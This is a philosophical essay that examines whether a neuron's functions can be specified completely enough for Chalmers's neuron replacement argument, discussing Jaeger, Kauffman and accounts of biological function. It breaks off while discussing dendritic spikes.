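# Can the functions of a living cell be specified completely enough for the neuron replacement argument?

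## The neuron replacement argument and the assumption it makes about cells

The neuron replacement argument is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind in which a surgeon replaces the cells of a conscious person's brain, one at a time, with artificial parts that do the same job, until no living brain cell remains. Defenders conclude that the person would stay conscious throughout, with the same experiences as before, and that consciousness therefore depends on how a brain is organised, not on what it is made of. Philosophers use the term substrate independence for the general claim that a mental state can occur in systems made of different materials. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen tries to defeat the best-known version of the argument in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), but he considers it perhaps the strongest case for substrate independence.

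The argument requires a part that does "the same job" as the cell it replaces. A part can do this only if the cell has a definite job, and a surgeon can order the part only if someone can write that job down. Here, a specification is a statement of everything a replacement must do to count as equivalent to the original cell. Defenders of the argument mostly assume that a living cell has a specification, but several biologists and philosophers doubt it.

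The argument mainly concerns neurons. A neuron receives signals on branches called dendrites and usually sends them along one long fibre, the axon. Protein channels in its outer membrane let charged atoms (ions) in and out. When enough positive charge builds up inside, the voltage across the membrane reverses for about a thousandth of a second, and this reversal, called an action potential or spike, travels down the axon. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. At most synapses, an arriving spike triggers the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses a narrow gap, binds to the next cell and makes that cell more or less likely to fire. The brain also contains glial cells, which feed neurons, insulate their fibres, and remove used neurotransmitter and debris, but do not send spikes down axons.

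### From Pylyshyn to Chalmers

The neuron replacement story entered the literature as an objection to the philosopher John Searle. Searle's Chinese room argument (1980) holds that a person who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters could produce sensible answers without understanding Chinese, so running a program is not enough for understanding. Searle held that understanding depends on the causal powers of brains. In *The 'causal power' of machines* (1980), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew out what he took to be an absurd consequence of this view. In his example, chips gradually replace more and more of your brain cells. Each chip is programmed to keep the input-output function of the cell it replaces, which is the rule that gives the cell's output for every history of inputs. You would go on talking exactly as you do now, but if Searle were right, at some point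 you would stop meaning anything by what you say.

Pylyshyn was writing about meaning, not experience, and he did not discuss whether a cell has a well-defined input-output function. His reply to anyone who thought the chips left something out was that someone could simulate whatever level Searle said mattered, whether neurons, protein molecules or atoms, in what Searle would consider the wrong material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a variant that uses Searle's own scenario against him. A patient called Otto loses neurons to disease, and surgeons install artificial ones that release real neurotransmitter from artificial sacs. Searle, in his room, follows a program to control each artificial neuron by radio, but neither he nor Otto knows that he is controlling neurons.

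The roboticist Hans Moravec instead presented the procedure as a route to personal survival. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) adapts the relevant part of his 1988 book *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon places a hand equipped with microscopic instruments on the exposed brain of an awake patient. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and detect the pulses passing among the neurons. From these measurements the surgeon writes a program that models the layer, feeds it the same inputs as the tissue, and tunes it until its signals match the originals almost perfectly. The patient then gets a button that switches the simulation in and the tissue out, and presses it a few times. If nothing feels different, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the disconnected tissue and starts on the next layer down. In another version, *Dualism through Reductionism*, Moravec has the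 surgeon work on clumps of about 100 neurons, and defends the view that a person is a pattern and a process that any suitable machinery could carry on.

Moravec at least explains where the specification comes from. The surgeon obtains it by matching the replacement's signals to the original's, and Moravec assumes that if they match during the operation, they will always match.

Most people now discuss the thought experiment in the form the philosopher David Chalmers gave it. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, credits Pylyshyn and others with earlier versions and applies the thought experiment to qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. His first chip replaces a single neuron. Small transducers convert electrical signals and chemical ions into a digital signal, the chip computes on that signal, and other devices convert the result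 back into electrical and chemical outputs. When the surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron too, an ordinary digital link can replace the transducers between the two chips. By the end every neuron is a chip, and biochemistry plays no essential part inside the system. Chalmers adds that if glial cells turn out to matter, they count as components and the surgeon replaces them as well.

### What has to stay the same

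Chalmers uses the story to support a principle of organisational invariance: any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system, at a fine enough grain, has the same experiences. Functional organisation is the pattern of causal dependence among a system's parts, their states, its inputs and its outputs, whatever the parts consist of. To specify one, according to Chalmers, you need to give

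- a number of components,
- for each component, a number of possible states, and
- a set of dependency rules, which fix how each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on the previous states.

The description includes nothing else about the components. The idea comes from the machine tables that Hilary Putnam and others used in the 1960s. Every line of such a table has the form "if the machine is in this state and receives this input, it goes into that state and produces that output". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) notes that these states are states of the whole machine. Chalmers's definition instead uses separate components, which an argument about replacing parts requires.

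A toy system makes the definition concrete. It has two components, A and B, each either on or off, with a switch for input and a lamp for output. Time goes in steps. A is on at the next step if the switch is on now and B is off now. B is on at the next step if A is on now. The lamp shines at the next step if B is on now. In every other case the item is off. Hold the switch on, start with both components off, and this happens:

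| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | off |
| 1 | on | off |
| 2 | on | on |
| 3 | off | on |
| 4 | off | off |

Step 4 is the same as step 0, so the cycle repeats and the lamp blinks, two steps bright and two dark. A pair of neurons could behave this way, with A exciting B, B inhibiting A, and "on" meaning that the cell fired within the last few milliseconds. So could two electrical relays, or two clerks with flags. Each pair realises the same organisation. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share an organisation and are in corresponding states. Chalmers includes the second condition because otherwise a sleeping twin would count as an isomorph of a waking one.

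If a chip replaces neuron B, coming on one step after A and acting on A as the neuron did, the table stays true and the lamp blinks as before. But suppose the living neuron tires, so that after a hundred cycles it comes on only when A has been on for two steps running. The living pair's cycle then lengthens from four steps to five, while the pair with the chip keeps its four-step cycle. The two-state description of B was therefore incomplete from the start, and no test shorter than a hundred cycles would have shown this. Fixing it means giving B more states (a count of past cycles, and a record of what A did one step earlier) and building a better chip. One such repair is enough for this toy neuron, but it is not obvious how many a real neuron would need, or whether any finite number would be enough.

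A system can be divided into parts and states at a coarser or finer grain. Chalmers remarks that at a very coarse grain, the brain's two hemispheres could count as a two-component system. He requires a grain fine enough to determine all the ways the system is disposed to behave. He thinks the level of whole neurons is likely fine enough. The paper offers no evidence for this, but the principle doesn't depend on it, because a finer grain can be used if whole neurons are too coarse.

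### The argument in five premises

1. One can specify the role of each brain cell, meaning everything a replacement must do to count as equivalent to it.
2. Some artificial part can fill that role.
3. Exchanging the cell for the part therefore preserves the brain's functional organisation, and the person's behaviour with it, at every step of the series.
4. If experience were lost along the way, it would either fade without the person noticing or vanish at a single swap.
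5. Both of these are implausible.

So experience goes with organisation, and a person whose brain cells have all given way to equivalent parts is as conscious as before.

Chalmers starts by supposing that a silicon isomorph of him could exist without any experience, which he aims to refute. He then describes the cases between himself and this "Robot". A teaching handout, *Fading qualia and dancing qualia* (Speaks, 2018), reduces the reasoning to two premises. The first is that if absent qualia are empirically possible, so are fading qualia. The second is that fading qualia are not empirically possible. This is a fair summary, but it combines premises 1 to 3 in its first premise, which holds only if a series of organisation-preserving swaps connects Chalmers to the Robot.

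*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents a cruder version of the argument in order to answer it. In this version, replacing one neuron with a chip makes a negligible difference, so repeating the step until the whole brain is silicon must produce a conscious result. This resembles the old proof that a single grain of sand is a heap, since taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Chalmers avoids this problem by allowing that experience might dwindle by degrees and then arguing, on separate grounds, that nobody could plausibly be in the intermediate states.

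Chalmers argues from the cases he calls fading and dancing qualia. In the fading case, a person partway through the neuron replacements, whom he names Joe, is at a basketball game with bright uniforms, a roaring crowd and a throbbing headache. If experience fades gradually, Joe sees a washed-out pink, hears a distant rumble and feels a mild twinge. Yet his organisation is intact, so he still exclaims over the vivid reds and complains about the noise, and on any account that ties judgement to functioning, he believes what he is saying. He is rational, awake and wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. People with blindness denial make errors this large, but unlike Joe, they have impaired reasoning. If experience instead disappeared at one particular swap, exchanging a single neuron, or perhaps a few molecules within it, could turn a whole field of experience on and off. No known fundamental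 law of nature has a jump like that.

Searle had instead imagined that, at the halfway stage, the patient goes blind, knows it, and listens in horror as his voice, outside his control, reports seeing a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient could not form the new belief that he is blind without some change in how the system works, and the thought experiment assumes there is no such change.

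The dancing qualia argument addresses the possibility that the silicon isomorph has experiences, but different ones, such as blue where the original has red. Chalmers imagines a series of brains between the two, with the proportion of silicon rising in steps of 10 per cent. Ten unnoticeable changes could not turn red into blue, so some neighbouring pair must have noticeably different experiences, though no more than a tenth of their parts differ. He then imagines installing the silicon circuit that makes up this difference in the first brain of the pair, as a backup to the living circuit, with a switch between them. Each flip changes the colour the subject experiences while staring at an apple, but the subject notices nothing, because the organisation is the same on either setting. Chalmers finds this even harder to accept than the case of Joe.

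He doesn't offer any of this as proof. He says that fading and dancing qualia are conceivable, and that an opponent may accept them along with the unwelcome consequences. His conclusion is about the actual laws of nature, so it leaves open whether some other possible world contains isomorphs without experience.

The absurdity in these cases depends on premise 3, and through it on premise 1. Joe's predicament is strange only because he functions perfectly. Chalmers grants that experience fades in ordinary life, for instance when someone falls asleep, but he sees no puzzle there because the person's functioning changes too. If each chip were slightly wrong, a long run of replacements might resemble falling asleep or a slow illness. Searle mentioned the possibility that the patient would gradually become paralysed. Chalmers sets this aside because his principle does not cover a system that has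 lost its organisation, and he says the same of the suggestion that silicon could never copy a neuron.

Critics have disputed different premises. Mogensen assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious neural activity has a certain holistic structure. These assumptions bear on the fading and vanishing of experience, and would apply even if every cell had a perfect specification. The philosophers Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith question whether anything but a living cell could perform a neuron's functions, and how close a copy has to be. The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger attacks premise 1 most directly.

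### Cells and planks

Jaeger's essay *The Cyborg Myth* (2026) criticizes the idea of uploading a mind to a computer, and treats what he calls the substitution argument as one of the main arguments for it. He credits Moravec with inventing the argument, but it first appeared eight years earlier. He reads it as a modern version of the ship of Theseus. In Plutarch's telling, the Athenians replaced the ship's planks as they rotted, until none of the old timber was left, and philosophers argued over whether it was still the same ship. Thomas Hobbes later complicated the puzzle by adding a second ship, built from the discarded planks.

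Jaeger accepts the puzzle as it applies to ships, but argues that cells are not planks. A plank is a static object of a given material and shape. A carpenter makes it separately and fits it into a stable design, and these facts determine what it contributes. A cell grows, maintains itself and helps to form a tissue that has no outside builder or blueprint. What it does depends on its position, its neighbours and its history, and the range of things it can do changes as they change. No designer gave it a function. Researchers assign functions to cells by abstraction, and their choices depend on what they can measure and what they want to explain.

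The comparison with the ship suits Moravec, who cared about whether the patient survives, better than it suits Chalmers, whose paper never mentions the ship and makes no claim about identity over time. It isolates premise 1 well, though I would emphasize that a plank is not really simple.

A plank in the ship of Theseus swells, creaks, burns and feeds shipworm. A shipwright can ignore most of this because, as Jaeger says, the ship has a precise use, an annual voyage to Delos, and that use determines which of the plank's effects count. Nobody built the brain for a particular use, so Chalmers relies on behaviour instead. An effect of a cell counts if it bears on what the whole person is disposed to do. Jaeger therefore has to show that the specification leaves out effects that make a difference to those dispositions, not just that cells do a great many things.

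Jaeger also says the argument begs the question because it presupposes that neurons communicate only by standard spikes passing through axons, dendrites and synapses. Moravec comes fairly close to presupposing this, since his surgeon checks the simulation by comparing signals. Chalmers does not, since his chip handles chemical inputs and outputs and his surgeon replaces glia if they matter. The charge does apply later in Chalmers's series, when digital links replace the chemistry between neighbouring chips, because anything the chemistry carried is then lost unless the specification includes it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to digital consciousness, uses "Neuron Doctrine" for the view that spikes are the only brain activity needed to explain cognition and consciousness. It notes that someone who rejects the doctrine may mean that the brain's chemistry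 matters in its own right, or only that the right algorithm has to include more than spikes. The second objection calls only for a longer specification, which premise 1 can accommodate.

Jaeger also objects that the swap takes time, that a living brain cannot be stopped while it happens, and that, for all we know, the mind is lost at one particular exchange. Moravec and Chalmers both have the replacement run alongside the living tissue before it takes over, which deals with much of the worry about interruption. Chalmers agrees that nobody can rule out a sudden loss of the mind, but he argues that it is implausible. Jaeger's essay does not address that argument.

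The objection to premise 1 has a practical form and a stronger, in-principle form, and Jaeger moves between them with little warning. The practical form is that we can never know a specification is complete. Any list of a neuron's functions may omit one that researchers have not thought of, and people are bad at noticing the alternatives they have failed to conceive. The in-principle form is that no complete list exists. Jaeger writes that it is impossible to summarise a cell's possible functions "in advance, and as a neat and finite list", and insists that this is more than a practical limitation.

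These have very different consequences. Jaeger says that the argument fails "right away" because we can never be sure the functions match. That doesn't follow, because a thought experiment may stipulate an equivalent part, just as it may stipulate a frictionless plane. Premise 1 can be true of a cell even if nobody ever finishes checking its specification. In the toy system, neuron B had a complete description even while everyone was using the wrong one. The practical form does threaten any use of the argument to reassure a real patient. Moravec's button would be poor evidence, since a mismatch might appear only after the surgeon had thrown the tissue away.

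The in-principle form would make premise 1 false, but showing that there is no finite list is not enough to establish it. Chalmers's definition requires states and dependency rules, and a short rule can cover endlessly many cases. The toy system's three rules, for example, determine what the lamp does for each of the infinitely many possible histories of the switch. A cell could therefore have an unlimited range of behaviour and still have a finite specification. Jaeger makes the stronger claim that a cell continually regenerates the rules of its own behaviour from within, and that its set of possible states cannot be defined precisely because its processes produce one another in a circular way. If he is right, a neuron lacks two of the three things Chalmers's definition requires, and no chip built to a fixed rule could count as its equivalent, however much engineers improved it.

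## What counts as a function of a cell, and whether functions can be listed in advance

Jaeger denies that anyone can list a cell's functions in advance, citing the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, who argues that no laws entail the course of evolution. Kauffman uses "function" in a biologist's sense, but Chalmers means something different by it. We need to distinguish the two senses before we can tell whether Kauffman's conclusion affects the replacement argument.

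### Why pumping is a function of the heart and thumping is not

The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Biologists call the pumping its function and the sound a side effect, although both are regular effects of the same muscle. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, observe that stating the heart's function helps to explain why hearts exist and sets a standard that a failing heart does not meet. Philosophers disagree about what could justify either the explanation or the standard.

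In the 1970s, Larry Wright defined the function of X as Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander took the "because" to refer to natural selection. On their account, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured earlier instances of that trait. Hearts exist now because ancestral hearts that pumped well helped animals survive and breed. Those hearts also thumped, but the thumping didn't help the animals, so it isn't a function of the heart. Pumping is still the function of a heart that can no longer pump, which is why doctors can call such a heart defective.

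The drawback of this account is that a trait's function depends on what it did in ancestors rather than on what it does today. Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that only recent selection should count, so traits that lost their use long ago would have no function. Mossio and colleagues reply that this still defines function by a trait's past rather than by what it does now.

In 1975 Robert Cummins defined a part's function, without reference to its history, as whatever the part contributes to some capacity of the larger system. Pumping is a function of the heart relative to the body's capacity to circulate blood. The heart's sound contributes nothing to that capacity, but it has a function when a cardiologist wants to explain how a body gives audible signs of a leaking valve. Critics find this account too permissive, since it seems to imply that the parts of a hurricane have functions. Carl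 Craver, who defends the approach, accepts that background assumptions from outside the theory determine which capacity is the right one to analyse.

Mossio and colleagues want a definition that covers both what a trait does now and why it is there. They start from systems that maintain themselves. A candle flame keeps its surroundings hot enough for combustion, vaporises wax and draws in oxygen, and in this way keeps up the reactions that produce the flame. They call this kind of circle organisational closure. A flame's ingredients have no separate functions, because they all converge on a single contribution. A living body, by contrast, builds many structures that help to maintain it in different ways. A trait of such a body has a function if

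- the trait contributes to maintaining the body's organisation,
- that organisation produces and maintains the trait, and
- the body makes other structures too, each with its own contribution.

The heart's pumping satisfies all three conditions. Its sound ordinarily fails the first, but Mossio and colleagues count it as a possible secondary function where there are doctors to listen, since a diagnosis can keep the patient, and therefore the heart, alive. They also count holding up spectacles as a possible secondary function of the nose, in addition to warming and humidifying air.

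These accounts mostly agree about hearts, but they come apart when a surgeon replaces the heart with a mechanical pump.

| Account of function | The heart's pumping | The heart's sound | The mechanical pump's pumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect that selection favoured | function | no function | no function from natural selection |
| Contribution to a capacity | function, relative to circulation | function only relative to another capacity, such as giving signs of disease | function, the same as the heart's |
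| Contribution to self-maintenance | primary function | side effect, or secondary function where doctors listen | useful to the body but not a function, because the body did not make the pump |

The last entry follows from how Mossio and colleagues treat oxygen and food, which they class as useful to the organism but not functional. They leave artefacts for separate treatment. A chip that replaced a neuron would be classed the same way as the pump, because it would have no ancestors and the body would neither build nor repair it. If the replacement argument required the chip to have the same function as the neuron in either the selective or the self-maintaining sense, the argument would fail regardless of the facts about neurons.

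### Dispositions, and who decides which ones matter

The argument requires neither. Chalmers defines functional organisation without reference to selection, purpose or self-maintenance. The dependency rules in his definition describe dispositions, meaning what a component would do in each of its states on each input. Salt was disposed to dissolve in water before there were chemists, and a neuron's disposition to fire under given conditions likewise does not depend on anyone's interest in it.

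Cummins's account comes closest to Chalmers's, because Chalmers also picks out a capacity of the whole system, the person's dispositions to behave. He uses it only to decide how much causal detail the description must include. The heart's sound shows how his account differs from the other two. Someone lying awake may hear their heartbeat and worry about it. If hearts were among the components, a description detailed enough to determine what this person would say and do would have to include the sound, regardless of what natural selection favoured hearts for doing. Some implanted pumps move blood continuously, without a beat. They do what natural selection favoured hearts for doing, but for this person they are not functional equivalents in Chalmers's sense.

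Jaeger's complaint that researchers assign functions by abstraction is therefore true of functions in Cummins's sense, and Craver would presumably agree. But it doesn't show that the dispositions are an artefact of research. Researchers' interests come in when someone decides which dispositions a replacement must share. This decision is necessary because no chip could share them all. For example, a neuron swells in fresh water and dies without glucose, and the brain's immune cells can eat it. Under Chalmers's behavioural standard, the decision has a right answer, but the standard doesn't include a procedure for finding it. The definition also doesn't specify what counts as an input, so whoever applies it to a brain has to do so.

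One definition of function makes Jaeger's claim true almost immediately. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed in 1987 that a trait has a function whenever it gives its owner a propensity that enhances survival. Mossio and colleagues repeat Peter McLaughlin's objection that, for any effect of a trait, one can imagine a situation in which it would help, so every trait has an indefinite list of functions. McLaughlin considered this a flaw in the definition, so it would be strange to treat the same result as a discovery about cells.

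### Kauffman's screwdriver

Kauffman gives a more serious reason to think that functions cannot be listed in advance. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) presents the general argument, and *The World Is Not a Theorem* (Kauffman and Roli, 2021) extends it to mathematics. The argument is as follows.

1. The parts of an organism exist for and by means of the whole. A part's function is the subset of its effects that helps to sustain the whole.
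2. Every part has many other effects, and in some circumstances one of these could turn out to be useful.
3. The possible uses of a thing have no definite number and no order, and nobody can deduce a new use from the known ones. So no algorithm can list them.
4. Evolution keeps turning effects that did nothing for the organism into functions.
5. These new functions are among the variables that a theory of evolution would have to contain. Since nobody can list them, nobody can write down in advance the space of possibilities in which evolution moves.
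6. Without that space there are no equations of motion, so no law entails what evolves.

Kauffman and Roli illustrate step 3 with a screwdriver. It can drive screws, open paint tins, wedge doors, scrape putty off windows or, tied to a stick, spear fish. They call the number of its uses "indefinite", rejecting specific answers such as 17 and 213 and doubting that anyone could know the number to be infinite. Nobody in 1265 could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection, and someone who had only seen an engine block used as a paperweight could not deduce that its corners can crack coconuts. Proteins are similar, since the same protein may conduct electrons, speed up a reaction, brace the inside of a cell or serve as a track for molecular motors. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024), which restates the argument, calls the discovery of such uses jury-rigging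 and says there can be no deductive theory of it.

For step 4, Longo and colleagues use the example of the swim bladder, which fish use to hold their depth. Water got into the lungs of some lungfish, and a sac containing both water and air could then evolve into an organ of buoyancy. Similarly, jaw bones evolved into the small bones of the middle ear. The swim bladder also gave worms and bacteria a new place to live, so one new organ changed what else could evolve. Longo and colleagues say that no one could name every such change open to human beings over the next three million years. On a billiard table, by contrast, the cushions determine every possible position of the balls before play begins.

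Step 3 is too strong, because a list can be in any order. A host can list party guests even though they have no natural order. The real obstacle to listing a screwdriver's uses is that some of them involve things that do not exist yet. Electrical wiring, for example, did not exist in 1265.

Kauffman and Roli also conclude that set theory cannot handle uses as they emerge over time, and that neither can numbers, equations or most of mathematics. They argue that the axiom of extensionality, by which two sets with the same members are the same set, fails because nobody can prove that the uses of a screwdriver are identical to those of an engine block. But the axiom only defines what makes two sets the same, and they can be the same even if nobody can find out that they are. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every pair of computer programs, whether both print the same numbers, yet each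 program prints a definite set of numbers. *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) treats an affordance, a possibility for action, as a relation between an actor, an object and an environment, and takes the properties of each into account. This brings uses within ordinary mathematics once someone has specified the actor, object and environment, though it does not provide a way to foresee inventions.

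Kauffman and Roli also argue that most complex things will never exist, so which ones do exist depends on history. There are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins 200 amino acids long. They imagine all 10⁸⁰ particles in the universe each making one protein every 10⁻⁴³ seconds, about the shortest physically meaningful time, and say that making every possible protein would take 10³⁷ times the age of the universe. Their own figures give 10¹²⁰ times, which strengthens the point. In the published reviews of *The World Is Not a Theorem*, one referee could not see what this had to do with set theory. It has little to do with specification either, because a protein that exists only through a long series of accidents still has a definite structure.

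The same referee asked whether the obstacle lies in our knowledge or in the world. Kauffman and Roli answered that it lies in the world, because possibilities are part of it. But in the article itself, they respond to an objection about Laplace's imagined intellect, which knows every force and position in nature, by saying they are "clearly referring to human impossibility". These answers support different conclusions. If listing functions in advance is impossible only for humans, Kauffman's argument supports the practical form of Jaeger's objection, that nobody can be sure a specification is complete, but not the in-principle form.

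In *The world beyond physics* (2022), the physicist Sauro Succi agrees with Kauffman that nobody will predict the heart from equations for its atoms, but replies that physicists rarely work at that level. They describe a flock by following a few groups of birds that move together. The equations for these groups include effective forces that appear in no equation for a single bird. Succi argues that our inability to list a system's contingencies does not prove that mathematics cannot describe it. He prefers the physicists' picture because it is simpler, but allows that Kauffman's may be right.

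In *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, van der Merwe asks what decides which functions are possible. Natural laws cannot, van der Merwe argues, because Kauffman says that evolution is free of them, and human intuitions cannot, because minds are products of evolution. If nothing decides it, cannibal zombies are as possible as swim bladders. A more ordinary answer is that what a thing can come to be used for depends on its properties, which a copy can share. The lungfish's lung, for example, could become a swim bladder because it was already a sac that held gas.

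### From the evolution of species to the life of one cell

Jaeger cites Kauffman and his colleagues for the view that no laws entail "the behavior and evolution of living beings". In their 2012 paper, they argue this only for evolution. They state that their thesis leaves room for a physical account of a heart that has already evolved, and Kauffman and Roli likewise accept models of organisms as they are at a given moment. As van der Merwe reads Kauffman, physics could in principle explain the heart's structure and composition, but not why its function is to pump rather than to make sounds. A surgeon who wants an equivalent part doesn't need to know why pumping is the heart's function.

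Longo and colleagues say that their view extends to the development of an individual, but they postpone that discussion and offer cell division as an example for now. Each division distributes proteins and membranes unevenly and creates new contacts between cells in the tissue, and a human body goes through millions of divisions a minute. The example fits the replacement argument poorly because nearly all neurons in an adult brain have permanently stopped dividing, though it fits glial cells better.

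Evolution also has resources that a single cell lacks. Over many generations, mutation produces new proteins and selection spreads them. Within one lifetime, a person's cells can combine their proteins in more ways than anyone could write down, but they use the same set of about 20,000 genes to make them, apart from scattered mutations.

A neuron can still acquire something like a new use, as a screwdriver does when someone uses it to make an electrical connection. The anaesthetic ketamine, which chemists first made in 1962, acts largely by blocking a channel that opens when the neurotransmitter glutamate binds to it. Everyone born before then already had neurons that were susceptible to ketamine, but this had never made any difference to them. An engineer who listed the chemicals that a neuron responds to in 1950 would have left ketamine out, and a patient whose neurons had been replaced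 with ones built to that list would have stayed awake when later given ketamine for surgery.

Whole regions of the brain can also change function. In people who have been blind from an early age, parts of the cortex that normally process vision respond to Braille. The cells there have acquired a new function in Cummins's sense, but their old dispositions may still explain the change. Some of the cells may always have been able to respond to touch, and others may have grown new synapses in ways that a sufficiently detailed rule could describe.

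Kauffman's examples illustrate how a cell's neglected properties can start to matter during a person's life, but they do not establish that the cell follows no fixed rule. Jaeger's claim that a cell regenerates its own rules needs separate support, which he would have to find in models of self-production such as those of Robert Rosen and Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr.

### Copying a thing without listing its uses

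Suppose a toolmaker copies a screwdriver using the same steel, with the same shape, mass and hardness. The copy can open paint tins, spear fish and do anything else people later discover that screwdrivers can do, even though the toolmaker has not listed any uses. Similarly, a replacement with the dispositions from which a cell's behaviour arises will also have that behaviour, including any that nobody has foreseen.

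*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro 2026) makes this reply precise with a mathematical model. The model represents a large-scale description of a system as a way of grouping its microscopic states, so that states in the same group count as the same. A description by temperature, for example, groups together all the arrangements of molecules that are equally hot. Kauffman's claim then involves two questions. The first is whether there is a complete vocabulary from which every description that might ever be needed can be built. The second is whether, given such a vocabulary, anybody can work out which of its terms will ever become relevant.

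For a finite system that follows a known deterministic rule, the answer to both questions is yes. The number of ways to group its states is finite (ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways), and the system eventually returns to an earlier state and repeats itself. One could therefore follow it until it repeats and note every variable that mattered. For a large system, this search might take more time and energy than anyone will ever have, and Palessandro accepts that it may be impossible in practice. If a system has infinitely many states, no vocabulary can describe every possible grouping of them, but most of those groupings have no physical meaning.

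The more instructive case is a machine whose variables can all be listed in advance. It has an endless row of bits, g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on, of which only g₀ is visible. At each step, a controller picks one hidden bit and copies it into g₀. If the controller is about to pick bits 2, 5 and 2, an observer who wants to predict g₀ over the next three steps needs to know only g₀, g₂ and g₅. The bits the observer needs to know change as the controller makes further picks.

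Palessandro compares two controllers. One picks the hidden bits in order, so we know in advance that each will be picked. The other runs a universal computation, and whether it ever picks a given bit depends on whether a corresponding program halts. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program. So no algorithm can determine for every bit whether it will ever matter, although anyone can calculate which bits matter at any particular step.

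The second machine has the feature that Kauffman attributes to life, since nobody can state in advance all the variables that will become relevant to it. Yet it runs on a fixed and fully stated rule. An engineer who built another machine with the same rule and starting state would have an equivalent in which the same bits mattered at the same steps, and would never need to know which bits those were. So even if nobody can list in advance everything that will become relevant to a system, it doesn't follow that the system can't be completely specified.

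Longo and colleagues could object that Palessandro assumes a fixed space of microscopic states, whereas the variables that matter in biology are organs and functions that did not exist beforehand. This objection is fair against a theory of evolution, which has to explain what hearts and swim bladders are for. It is weaker against copying a cell, because two machines that go through matching states behave alike, however biologists later describe them.

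### What a copy in another material leaves out

The toolmaker's success depended on using the same steel. Suppose instead that someone in 1265 makes the copy from a hard ceramic, matches the shape, and hides a weight in the handle to match the mass. This copy passes every test that anyone alive could devise. It fails 700 years later, when someone lays it across two live terminals and no current flows, because the ceramic does not conduct electricity as steel does. Technicians now buy ceramic screwdrivers for this reason. The maker of the ceramic copy matched shape, mass and hardness because those were the properties that seemed to matter, and conductivity was not one of them.

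The reply to Kauffman replaces the list of uses with a list of properties. Nobody has to write that list if the copy is made of the same material, because the copy will have the same properties anyway. A neuron rebuilt molecule for molecule would have every disposition of the original, but it would also be a living neuron, so replacing the original with it would show nothing about substrate independence. A silicon part would share only the properties that somebody chose to give it and any others that silicon happens to have in common with the cell. Kauffman's argument fails against copying as such, but it does give a reason to doubt that choice of properties.

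Suppose an engineer building Palessandro's second machine wants to save parts by leaving out any hidden bit that will never be picked. No general method can identify those bits. This strict result does not apply to a brain, because a brain is not an infinite machine, but a similar practical problem does. Nobody can search through everything a brain might do, so an engineer who leaves out a property of the neuron has to assume, without being able to check, that it will never matter.

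An engineer could try to avoid the bet by having the chip compute the neuron's physics instead of a list of its functions. This is close to Pylyshyn's suggestion of simulating whatever level the critic thinks important. The designer would choose the laws and the starting arrangement of the molecules, and the model would calculate consequences that nobody had thought of. A good enough model from 1950 would have included the glutamate channel and therefore its susceptibility to ketamine. But the model can respond to ketamine only if the chip has a sensor for it, and someone has to have thought of fitting one. Outputs have the same problem, since the model may correctly calculate that the cell is leaking some molecule while the chip has no means of releasing it.

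Simulating the physics therefore means that the list has to cover only what crosses the boundary between the chip and whatever remains alive. This helps because, while people can keep finding new uses for a screwdriver, a neuron's neighbours can respond only to what reaches them: ions and other molecules, mechanical force, heat and electric fields. That is a short list of kinds, although it includes many different molecules. As the surgeon replaces more cells, the boundary moves outwards until it lies where the brain meets the blood, the surrounding fluid and the nerves of the body. Sensors there still have to register hormones, drugs, glucose and temperature.

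If a neuron affected the rest of the brain only through its spikes, engineers could build a replacement that matched the spikes and ignored the chemistry. But if a neuron also changes its neighbours in other ways, or fires partly to serve its own metabolism, as some biologists propose, then a replacement that matched only the spikes would leave out some of what the neuron does.

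## What a neuron does besides firing

The simplest specification of a neuron covers only spikes. It has an input for each synapse, an output for the axon, and a rule for when the cell fires. The standard rule is the integrate-and-fire model, which goes back to the physiologist Louis Lapicque in 1907. It tracks only the voltage V across the cell's membrane, measured from its resting level. V leaks away at a steady rate. Each spike at an excitatory synapse raises V by a fixed amount, and each spike at an inhibitory synapse lowers it. When V reaches a threshold θ, the cell fires and V drops back to rest.

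A chip could easily follow this rule, but it would be a poor replacement for a neuron. Some of what the model leaves out would only complicate the firing rule. Other omissions are more serious because they involve signals other than spikes.

### Computation in the dendrites

A dendrite's membrane contains channels that open and close with voltage, and a dendrite can produce spikes of its own, some of which never reach the cell body. The integrate-and-fire model leaves this out and treats dendrites as wires that carry voltage to the cell body. Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found an unusual kind of dendritic spike in slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. They placed one electrode on a neuron's cell body and another on one of its dendrites, then injected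 current into the dendrite. The dendrite produced spikes carried by calcium, and cadmium, which blocks calcium channels, abolished them. In 17 of 37 cells, these dendritic spikes set off ordinary spikes at the cell body.

An ordinary spike is the same size however strong the stimulus, but the calcium spikes were largest when the current just reached threshold and shrank as it grew stronger. On the curve that Gidon and colleagues fitted to 12 dendrites, a current 39 per cent above threshold produces a spike about 37 per cent as large as one at threshold. One neuron fired when the dendritic current was 260 or 275 picoamperes, but not when it was lower or higher.

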